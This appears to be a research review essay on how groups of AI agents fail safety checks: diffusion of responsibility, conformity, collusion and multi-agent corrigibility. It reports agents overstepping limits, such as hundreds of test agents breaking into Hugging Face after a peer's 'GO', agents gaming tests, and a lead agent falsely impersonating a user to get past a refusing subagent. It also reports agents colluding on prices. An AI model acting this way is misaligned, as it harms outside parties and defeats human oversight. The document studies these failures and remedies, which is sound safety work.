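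Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of the original gap. Testing and noticing account for about 7 points, and attempted fixes for another 13. Failing to attempt fixes may therefore have mattered more than failing to test or notice, although this split depends on the order in which the analysis adds the behaviors.

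The 84% figure does not establish a cause, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the checks. A more cautious agent might both test more and write a safer program. The labeling model also had access to each program's performance, so it may have identified attempted fixes more readily in runs that ended well, even though it had to support each label with a quotation.

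On the news task, the same behaviors account for only 16% of the gap, an effect that was not statistically significant. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied earlier versions of both tasks and suggest another explanation. Single agents mostly combined a language model's judgment with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while teams almost always relied on the language model alone. When a manager divides a task, a limit that applies to the whole program can be left out of the instructions for its parts, so a programmer may omit it because they never received it, not because they expect someone else to handle it.

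### One owner or eight

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested two changes to the team. In one, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could edit any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, the lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points and the specification raised it by 15. Together they raised it by 32, more than the single agent's advantage.

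Unlike the lead, the specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably made programmers more cautious within their own modules. On the news task, the lead alone made no clear difference, but the lead and specification together recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Reviews by a dedicated agent, a fellow programmer or the manager did not reliably help either, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

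Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the system's safety also failed to close the gap. Like the safety lead, these programmers had instructions to fix problems in any module. The main difference was that eight agents had this duty instead of one. This failure is therefore some of the better evidence for diffusion of responsibility.

### Agents that serve different users

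Unlike the programmers, who worked toward a shared goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user and had to share a limited resource. For comparison, a single coordinator served all the users. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
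|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings. The coordinator honored one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

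The computing budget comes closest to the bystander pattern. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of 16, so the average number of active agents per group fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the average number of active agents rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4.

Some restraint made sense because the budget could not cover every job, and groups of different sizes had different jobs and budgets. But no agent was responsible for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead without jobs of its own improved the results at every group size. Agents also failed to prioritize in the merge queue, where they merged the more valuable of two changes first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random order.

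The clinic failures look similar, but unclear priorities probably explain them better than diffusion of responsibility does. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. But each patient had their own agent, so responsibility was fairly clear. The agents mostly offered a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. With firmer instructions about same-day booking, following up and using information from other callers, success rose from 71% to 95%.

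In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in about a third to half of runs that agent ordered without reading it. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, an agent made a change that violated the request of another agent's user, such as removing an item the user wanted. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these changes caused the poor results.

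Misconduct toward a peer can benefit the group. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a developer who looks only at the group's total score would miss the misconduct.

### Organizations that leave out objectors

Shen and colleagues found that groups of agents with a shared goal can also act less ethically than a single agent. Besides the two software tasks, they wrote ten requests for business advice, based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized. One request was for advice on how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. Either a single agent or an organization of agents in different roles wrote a proposal. A grading model scored each proposal's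 ethics from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

With Opus 4.1, the organizations scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than the single agent, but higher on business value. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated a sample of 74 proposals without knowing who wrote them also judged the organizations' proposals less ethical.

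Some agents objected by email. Their colleagues ignored the objections, then stopped writing to those agents and continued with the ones who were willing to help. Excluding objectors like this can make a proposal less ethical even if no agent changes its mind.

Reviewers missed problems too. On the news task, one agent designed a balanced ranking method, then approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation and didn't mention that the plan conflicted with its own design. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make other agents examine their own work less. Their transcripts are consistent with this, but testing it would require comparing the same team with and without the reviewer.

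The gap varies by model and task. It nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on the business and sepsis tasks but not on the news task. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organizations, with clear differences in only some scenarios. Three of the four later Claude models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested had large gaps on the sepsis task, although the teams were organized differently.

### The Hugging Face break-in

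In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No person directed the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

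The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. They assigned each other work, at first to find ways to cheat on the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Some agents used their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a reasoning trace, presented by OpenAI researchers, in which an agent justified continuing with the words "peers doing it". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't permit it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and went ahead, though the other agent had no authority to approve the attack.

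Other agents resisted. Some judged the attack unethical and left. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another told it not to. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These objections blocked particular steps but not the attack. As in Shen and colleagues' organizations, when objectors left, the willing agents continued without them.

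People missed warnings as well. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know that the board existed or understand what it meant. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It later found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

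### Did the group change its members?

The group may have led its members to do things they would not have done alone, or agents that were already inclined to misbehave may have gathered on the message board.

There is good evidence that the board attracted agents that had unusually hard tasks and were already inclined to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though that set was only 22% of the test. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had also become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the group made its members behave worse but is unsure how much, because they may have welcomed a justification for what they were already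 doing.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Peer pressure could explain this, but about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same internal model, and copies of one model with similar tasks could have made the same choice separately once they learned that an attack was possible. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent showed that it could read Hugging Face's private files, which suggests that opportunity mattered as well as peer approval.

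The agents' stated reasons for joining are inconclusive. METR used a model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. Agents may also leave out their peers' influence, as most of the Qwen2-72B answers did in Weng and colleagues' conformity test.

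The best evidence that the group changed its members' behavior comes from agents that acted against their own stated judgment or interests. The agent that received the "GO" message had already explained why it should stop. Another agent had much of its budget left and worried that an experiment for the group would end its own chance of success, but agreed after others urged it to. This second case is weaker evidence because the agent also believed it had already spoiled its chances.

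An agent can already be inclined to obey its peers. OpenAI had trained its agents to work with other agents on some tasks, and this may have taught them to accept assignments from unfamiliar agents. That habit would appear only when another agent gave an order, so obedience to peers and prior inclination overlap as explanations.

The evidence supports both explanations. Selection explains much of which agents reached the board, and the group's influence explains how agents looking for a way to cheat on a test ended up taking part in a large attack on another company. It is much less clear how much of that influence came from shared discoveries and how much from approval or orders.

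METR's transcripts can't separate these influences because they cover only agents that used the board. Researchers could first compare these agents with others that had the same impossible tasks but never found the board. If those other agents attacked outside systems about as often, the group would matter less than it seems. Researchers could also check whether the agents on the board had considered such attacks before reading any messages.

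An experiment in a sealed copy of the test environment would be more conclusive. Researchers could stop agents just before they first read the board, then continue each run several times, showing no messages in one version, only the discoveries in another, and the discoveries plus peers' approval or orders in others. If the discoveries alone produced as many attacks as the full board, opportunity would be enough to explain them. If adding approval or orders produced more attacks, peers would have changed the agents' behavior. Including agents that had less reason to cheat because their tasks were solvable would show whether the group could recruit agents that were not already looking for a way around the rules.

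OpenAI has withdrawn the main model from research use, and METR could not run it. Researchers could start instead with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

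## What reduces these failures and what it costs

An agent that resists its peers' errors may also reject their corrections, as Gemma-2-9B did. Hussain and Nielbo scored six ways of reducing conformity on *resistance*, the share of right answers a model keeps when four peers agree on a wrong one, and *receptivity*, the share of wrong answers it corrects when the four peers are right.

### The price of standing firm

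With no remedy, the 23 models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity on the MMLU questions used for this comparison. The table shows how many percentage points each method added or removed.

| Method | What the model reads | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation | An instruction to focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
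| Empowered persona | A statement that it is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Anchored reconsideration | An instruction to change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection | An instruction to reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first | An instruction to work through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods require an immediate answer. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted them with the untreated baseline on MMLU, the six points fell close to a straight line (R² = 0.88), with receptivity falling about two points for each point of resistance gained. GPQA and SimpleQA gave similar lines. Question distillation came closest to gaining as much resistance as it lost in receptivity, at about two points above the MMLU line, so wording has a small effect. Anchored reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo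 wrote specifically to avoid the trade-off, did not avoid it.

The net effect of reflection depends on how often a lone dissenter is right. Suppose one agent in a group of five disagrees with the other four. Reflection gains 7.9 points if that agent is right and loses 15.3 if it is wrong, so it improves the agent's accuracy only if lone dissenters are right about twice as often as the four they disagree with. In a competent group, lone dissenters are usually wrong. If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, exactly one is wrong on 36% of questions and exactly one is right on only 3%. Correlated errors narrow this gap, but a group would have to be wrong very often before reflection improved accuracy. Reflection might still be useful if a lone dissent prompts someone to check the answer.

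### Why new evidence can beat the line

Four unanimous peers look much the same to an agent whether they are right or wrong, so an instruction to trust them less reduces their influence in both cases. To treat the cases differently, the agent needs information that depends on which answer is true. If it could run a check that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whatever its peers answer, then by following the check it would keep 90% of its right answers and correct 90% of its wrong ones.

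Reasoning seems to have worked as such a check on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer. Resistance rose there by 7.2 points, as mentioned earlier, and receptivity by 9.6. On GPQA, resistance rose by 4.7 points but receptivity fell by 10.0, much as with the other methods. Hussain and Nielbo had already seen the pattern when they separated the 20 MMLU subjects from the 37 that depend on recall, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way. Reasoning also makes answers longer, at up to 2,048 tokens instead of a single letter.

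A model may have useful information that it fails to use, such as how sure it was before it read its peers' answers. A better prompt might still beat the line by drawing on that information, though none of the five tested did so reliably.

Outside sources should help with questions that reasoning can't settle, though Hussain and Nielbo did not test them. Pitre and colleagues found that giving debating agents retrieved documents cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining facts from several sources. They did not compare this with a single agent that had the same documents, so the gain may have come from the extra information rather than from better handling of disagreements. Timing probably matters, since agents in these debates were more likely to ignore a tool's result once they had agreed. In the discount-code job, an agent should query the shop's database before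 any agent proposes an answer about the price format.

### Independent answers and different models

Having agents commit to an answer before they read the other agents' answers adds almost no computation, and a vote on those initial answers often makes debate unnecessary. This precaution does not help with a hidden profile, where each agent's own facts point to the wrong choice.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues went further by generating ten answers and starting the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

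The final results improved much less. For Qwen, debate from these varied answers beat a plain vote by 2.8 points on commonsense questions but trailed it by 2.1 points on MMLU. The selection may be part of the reason, because it discards repeated answers. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, only one of the five selected answers is right. The developer also pays for twice as many first answers.

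Mixing model families makes errors less correlated, as earlier comparisons showed, but it does not prevent false consensus. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro. They disagreed at first on 1,963, and on 24% of those they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The study had no comparison group of three copies of one model, so it does not show how mixing affected that rate. Mixing can also do harm if it brings in a weaker model that persuades the others.

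Switching to a different model does not prevent all of these failures either. Ma and colleagues tested ten models in company workflows they had built, and four of the five failures they studied occurred with every model. GPT-5.6 Terra sent a contract to the wrong reviewer least often, in 16.7% of runs, but it let restricted information reach an employee in 66.7% of runs.

### Names and confidence in messages

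Hiding who wrote a message removes cues that can mislead an agent, such as the safety credentials in Soffer and colleagues' experiment or the authorship of edits in Mediratta and colleagues'. But agents still see the answers, and for Hu and Qu's small models, the answers alone caused most of the harm.

Anonymity also hides useful information, such as which agent has a good track record or has opened the database. A more promising rule would remove titles and group labels but keep the source of each claim. These experiments did not test that combination, so its effect on a working group is unknown.

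Confidence would be a useful thing to share if it reflected accuracy. Pitre and colleagues found that it often doesn't, because agents in their debates grew more confident even when they were wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained agents to state their confidence more accurately. If an agent states a confidence w, between 0 and 1, the training reward is proportional to

log(w) if the answer is right, and log(1 − w) if it is wrong.

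An agent that is right 70% of the time and states confidence w receives an average reward of 0.7 log(w) + 0.3 log(1 − w), which is highest when w is 0.7. Claiming 99% confidence would lower the average from −0.61 to −1.39, because the penalty for a confident mistake is large. The training also rewarded correct answers in debate, so that agents would learn when to rely on a confident peer.

To isolate the effect of confidence, Zhu and colleagues trained comparison agents only to choose the best answer. Both groups started with varied first answers. Over six benchmarks, the agents that shared their confidence scored higher by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The gain is small for a method that requires retraining, which developers cannot do if they can only send prompts to a commercial model.

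Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, argue that filtering messages by confidence can strengthen conformity, because confident wrong answers pass the filter. They instead use a small separate program that compares how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are after each round, then chooses which peers each agent will read. They report higher accuracy with fewer tokens than other forms of debate. The program learns from whether the final answers are right, so it needs training questions with known answers, but the language models themselves don't change.

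### When to ask a person

A system can also leave uncertain decisions to a person. Wang and colleagues propose a rule for this:

1. The agents debate for four rounds, and each gives a probability for every answer option.
2. A program averages these probabilities.
3. Using questions with known answers, it finds a cutoff that the right option's average probability meets at least 95% of the time.
4. For each new question, it keeps every option that meets the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

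If the new questions resemble the earlier ones, the options kept will include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. This does not mean that when only one option remains, it is right 95% of the time. The cutoffs also show how overconfident the agents were. The cutoff for engineering questions was only 0.5%, because in about one case in twenty the debating agents had given the right answer a lower probability than that.

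The debates ended with 586 unanimous wrong answers and 3,434 unanimous right ones. The rule flagged 81.9% of the wrong answers but also 31.9% of the right ones, so a person would have to review about 1,575 answers to catch 480 errors. About 4% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, compared with 15% of all the unanimous answers. On law questions, the rule was nearly useless as a filter because it flagged 97.5% of the wrong answers and 95.9% of the right ones.

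A much simpler rule, asking a person whenever the top option's average probability was below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong answers and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate rule also gives the reviewer a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right answer. Both rules require a fixed set of options, which most agent tasks don't have. Each debate used twelve model calls.

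### Predicting premature consensus

Stepping in only when a debate is about to go wrong would take fewer resources. In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues reported how well several methods could predict this. After each round in 304 debates, the methods were used to predict whether premature consensus would begin in the next round. GPT-4.1-mini, given the full discussion, was correct in 53% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been correct 56% of the time. Its score for individual rounds was 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

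A small statistical model did better using only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, such as how many agents had just joined the majority. It classified 66% of debates correctly and flagged 69% of the cases, but 40% of its warnings were false.

These results are for predicting premature consensus one round ahead, which is harder than recognizing it afterward. A stronger judge might do better. The labels were also uncertain, since two rounds of labeling by a language model agreed on only 81% of debates. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on the warnings improves answers, so it is too early to rely on the warnings to decide when a group needs help.

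### Blocking false claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks every message before it reaches another agent. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a small classifier compares each with a record of claims the system has already confirmed. The layer passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message and the conflicting evidence to the agent that wrote it, to be rewritten.

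Claims that neither follow from the record nor contradict it are the difficult cases. In speed mode, which uses the least compute, the layer labels them as uncertain and forwards them. In balanced mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator. In strict mode, it checks them all against a knowledge base.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer by planting a false claim, sometimes disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table shows averages over three frameworks. A usable result is one that completes the task without the false claim.

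| Defense | False claim kept out of the result | Usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Tracking layer, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracking layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracking layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

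Counting blocked errors is not enough to judge a method. The filter kept the false claim out of most results, but usually by preventing the agents from finishing the task. The layer avoids this by removing individual claims.

Xie and colleagues' summary figure for the layer, preventing final spread in at least 89% of runs, is the average for the speed mode. That mode's lowest rate was 58.3%, in LangGraph, when the claim was disguised as policy. When the layer could check claims but not block them, it kept the false claim out of only 3.1% of results, compared with 2.2% with no defense, and still used about 35,000 tokens per run.

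The layer's reliability depends on the accuracy of the record it checks. In the discount-code job, strict mode would catch the claim that prices are in dollars if it checked the live database. If it relied on the outdated comment, it would confirm the error and from then on block any agent that reported the right format. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base for their tests themselves, so a developer without such a good source should expect weaker protection.

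### Diagnosing, repairing and retesting a workflow

The EAIR toolkit by Ma and colleagues changes the workflow around the agents instead of screening their messages. An auditing agent reads the record of a run, finds where the failure arose, cites the steps that show it and states what has to change. A second agent edits the workflow's code, and a third either approves the repair or returns it with objections. The repaired workflow then runs again on the same task with the same models.

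In the workflow where an assistant passed on confidential records, the repair attached the employee's permissions to the request, so the specialist agent could no longer treat the request as the assistant's own. In 20 new runs, the system disclosed no restricted information and still responded to the task every time. Another repair required an independent check of the evidence before an agent could record the cause of an incident. The third agent approved this repair only after four rounds of review.

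Across all five workflows, the original failure occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, all in the chain that misreported whether a discount had been approved. This is encouraging, but 20 runs per workflow is a small test. A workflow that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs. The retests also used a single model setup, whereas the original failure rates were averages over ten models, so the two can't be compared directly. In the contract workflow, all 20 contracts contained a serious flaw and the agents escalated every one, so the test doesn't show whether the repaired workflow would escalate sound contracts too.

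New audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 further findings, of which 14 were related interaction risks, 14 were other operational failures and two were unproven leads. Repairing one boundary doesn't make a workflow safe, so a developer should expect to audit and repair it again. The results also depend on which model does the auditing. GPT-5.6 Sol identified all 44 planted failures in a test set, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning identified 18 with the same instructions.

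### Which remedies have been tried on frontier models

Much of this evidence comes from models well below the current frontier:

| Remedy | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Instructions against conformity, reasoning first | 23 downloadable models with 14 to 70 billion parameters |
| Retrieved documents in debates | Downloadable models with 3 to 120 billion parameters |
| Varied first answers, trained confidence | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
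| Choosing which peers each agent reads | Mainly Qwen3-8B |
| Asking a person | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B |
| Message tracking | GPT-4o-mini splits and checks the claims |
| Workflow repair | Failures measured on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, with repairs retested on one setup |
| A named safety lead | Five Claude models, up to Mythos Preview |

Of the remedies, the safety lead has the best evidence from highly capable models. It closed the whole sepsis gap when combined with a written specification. Workflow repairs also have a good chance of working with new models, because some of them don't depend on an agent's judgment. For example, a payment system that rejects anything above the $40 cap does so whichever model requests the payment.

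Prompts are the least likely of these fixes to carry over from one model to another. Among the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, the devil's advocate prompt lowered resistance in 14. The empowered persona raised average resistance but lowered it in eight models. A developer who relies on such a prompt would have to measure both resistance and receptivity again with every new model.

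## What tests of a single agent can reveal about a group

A developer who measures resistance and receptivity again for every new model is still testing one agent at a time, with scripted peers. Most safety testing before a release works in a similar way. The argument that this is not enough has three premises:

1. Developers test mostly single agents for safety.
2. Some failures of groups have no counterpart in a single agent.
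3. Deployment puts agents into group situations that the tests did not contain.

If all three are true, a group of agents may be unsafe even if every agent in it passes single-agent tests. The tests are still useful, because an agent that behaves badly alone will often behave badly in a group too.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raised this concern earlier. It distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven factors that make them more likely, such as network effects and selection pressures. In a passage that Anderson quotes, it warns of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Hammond and Anderson both work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected researchers.

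Anderson's clearest example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had Claude split their attack into tasks that looked harmless, which went to Claude subagents. Subagents that reliably refuse requests they can recognize as harmful would not have helped, because they never received any. But the agent that divided up the attack may have known enough to refuse, and a single-agent test could have checked whether it would.

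### What developers test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's main test of behavior. In about 4,100 sessions per model, a second model called the investigator tries to draw out misconduct in simulated scenarios. The investigator also plays any other agents in the scenario. Anthropic lists multi-agent scenarios among seven blind spots of this test, because the investigator may not reproduce how real agents interact.

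The card also reports capability tests of real groups. Teams had to rebuild 166 programs from the finished software and its documentation. Five agents working as peers reached a score of 60% twice as fast as a single agent, and a lead agent with subagents had the highest final score. Anthropic compared the teams on score, speed, tokens and cost, but not on whether the agents misled each other or neglected checks.

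In August, Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses. This omits a test in the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic reported that a multi-agent system scored 86.6% on web research, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent. That was also a capability test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities. The September card repeats one of those tests with a newer model and mentions the gap in the safety audit but does not close it.

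These cards all come from Anthropic, so they support the premise better for that company than for other developers. However, Reid and colleagues name multi-agent evaluation as a general gap. Anthropic has also studied how groups misbehave, for example in its experiments on agents with conflicting instructions, but it published that work separately as research.

Reid and colleagues point out that an organization's agents will increasingly deal with agents that belong to customers, suppliers and strangers, so no developer can assemble the whole group before deployment. Even agents that are tested separately can end up interacting. OpenAI's agents met on a message board that nobody had planned. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

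### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people stop or correct it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each agent is corrigible on its own.

Their example begins with an agent that can launch an advertising campaign without permission, wait for a manager's decision, or cancel the campaign. The agent doesn't know how much the campaign would earn, but the manager does. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than launching, because the manager would stop only campaigns that lose money. In the model, though, the manager approves a campaign worth u with probability

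e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the manager approves a campaign that would lose 1 unit 27% of the time and rejects one that would earn 1 unit equally often. Waiting can therefore cost the agent a good campaign.

Suppose the agent's estimate of the profit follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent is then corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β both equal 1, an agent that expects a profit of 0.48 waits, and one that expects more than 0.5 launches without asking.

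Now two agents each control one campaign. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the total profit is 40% of what the first campaign would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. The table shows the profit agent 1 expects, followed by the profit agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
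|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 cancels. Each agent is therefore corrigible alone. But if both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Both have now bypassed the manager, and neither gains by changing its choice. An agent that waits gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

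The margins in the table are small because 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, but the problem does not depend on how close the value is to that limit. By the same formulas, launching together is stable whenever each agent expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other campaign to lose the same amount. For some of these values, waiting together is also stable.

The problem disappears if the campaigns' profits add up. Agent 2's choice then changes the value of all three of agent 1's options by the same amount, so an agent that would wait alone also waits in a group of any size. A small departure from additive profits can be enough to change this. If running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will launch once the other does, because 0.4 + 0.15 is more than 0.5.

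The proof makes strong assumptions. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and always maximize expected profit. They also disagree about which campaign is good, though copies of one model reading the same reports would have little reason to disagree. The proof shows that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible, but it does not estimate how often language-model agents would bypass a manager.

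### How far scripted peers can go

A tester could find this problem with one agent by telling it that another agent is about to launch a losing campaign and checking whether it still waits. Scripted peers work well when the tester knows which messages or actions an agent will face, as in the conformity experiments or a single round of debate.

The method works less well when agents' choices depend on what they expect from each other. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two nations' agents responding to a cyber threat. Each agent gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. An agent does best by waiting if the other waits and by acting if the other acts, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. A scripted test could measure these preferences perfectly and still not show which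 of these outcomes the agents would reach.

Testers also have to think of the right situations to script. Anthropic found one case while monitoring internal use of Fable 5.1. A user had told the model to post a code review, but a subagent refused, reasoning that a message from another agent was not the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and, writing as the user, falsely told it that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. An automatic permission check blocked the command.

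The first subagent would have passed a test of its own behavior by refusing. A test of the lead agent could have revealed the deception, but only if the tester had scripted a subagent that refuses. Anthropic saw workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, so even with that script, a tester might have needed thousands of runs.

### From small groups to large ones

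Small groups are cheaper to test than large ones, and a developer who tests several sizes can spot some problems that grow with the group, such as the unmerged work in Anthropic's game-building experiment. But whether a larger group does worse depends on the task. In the dining philosophers game, the larger group deadlocked less often.

Small groups are least informative about rare discoveries that spread. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment and tells all the others if it does. In a group of four, the chance that at least one agent finds it is 0.4%. In a group of 1,200, about the number that met on OpenAI's message board, the chance is 70%, and then all 1,200 can use it. A developer could run the small group a hundred times and probably never see an agent find the way out. A better test would be to give one agent in the small group the discovery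 at the start and see what the others do with it.

### Whether better judgment is enough

Some group failures may disappear as individual agents improve. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 handled a lying scout, hidden profiles and conflicting instructions better than most other models did. An agent can prevent such failures if it notices the problem and acts on it.

Better judgment helps less when each agent is already doing what its user asked. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same costs and each was supposed to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Testing a seller alone can't reveal this collusion because it has nobody to collude with, and a more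 capable seller might be better at colluding.

Training an agent to handle others well, for instance by resisting manipulation, can also have side effects that appear only in a group, even if it sounds like an improvement for a single agent. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and withheld refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

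The most capable models have not been consistently better in groups. Mythos Preview had the largest safety gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. Anthropic concludes that aligning each agent separately does not naturally produce coordination. Better judgment will probably remove many failures of trust and communication, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to prevent collusion or the neglect of duties assigned to no agent.

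### When copies misbehave together

A low rate of misconduct in single-agent tests is less reassuring if copies of a model misbehave at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of sabotaging their work. If they act independently, about ten will, and the others can help find and repair the damage. If they all react to the same trigger, the average is still ten, but 99% of the time none of them sabotages its work, and 1% of the time all 1,000 do, leaving no copies to help with repairs.

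A shared trigger is also easy to miss in testing. Anthropic draws its audit from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. If a trigger occurs in one situation in a thousand, a random set of that size would include it about twice on average, and 12% of such sets would not include it at all. But if the trigger is in a codebase that every agent reads, they all encounter it.

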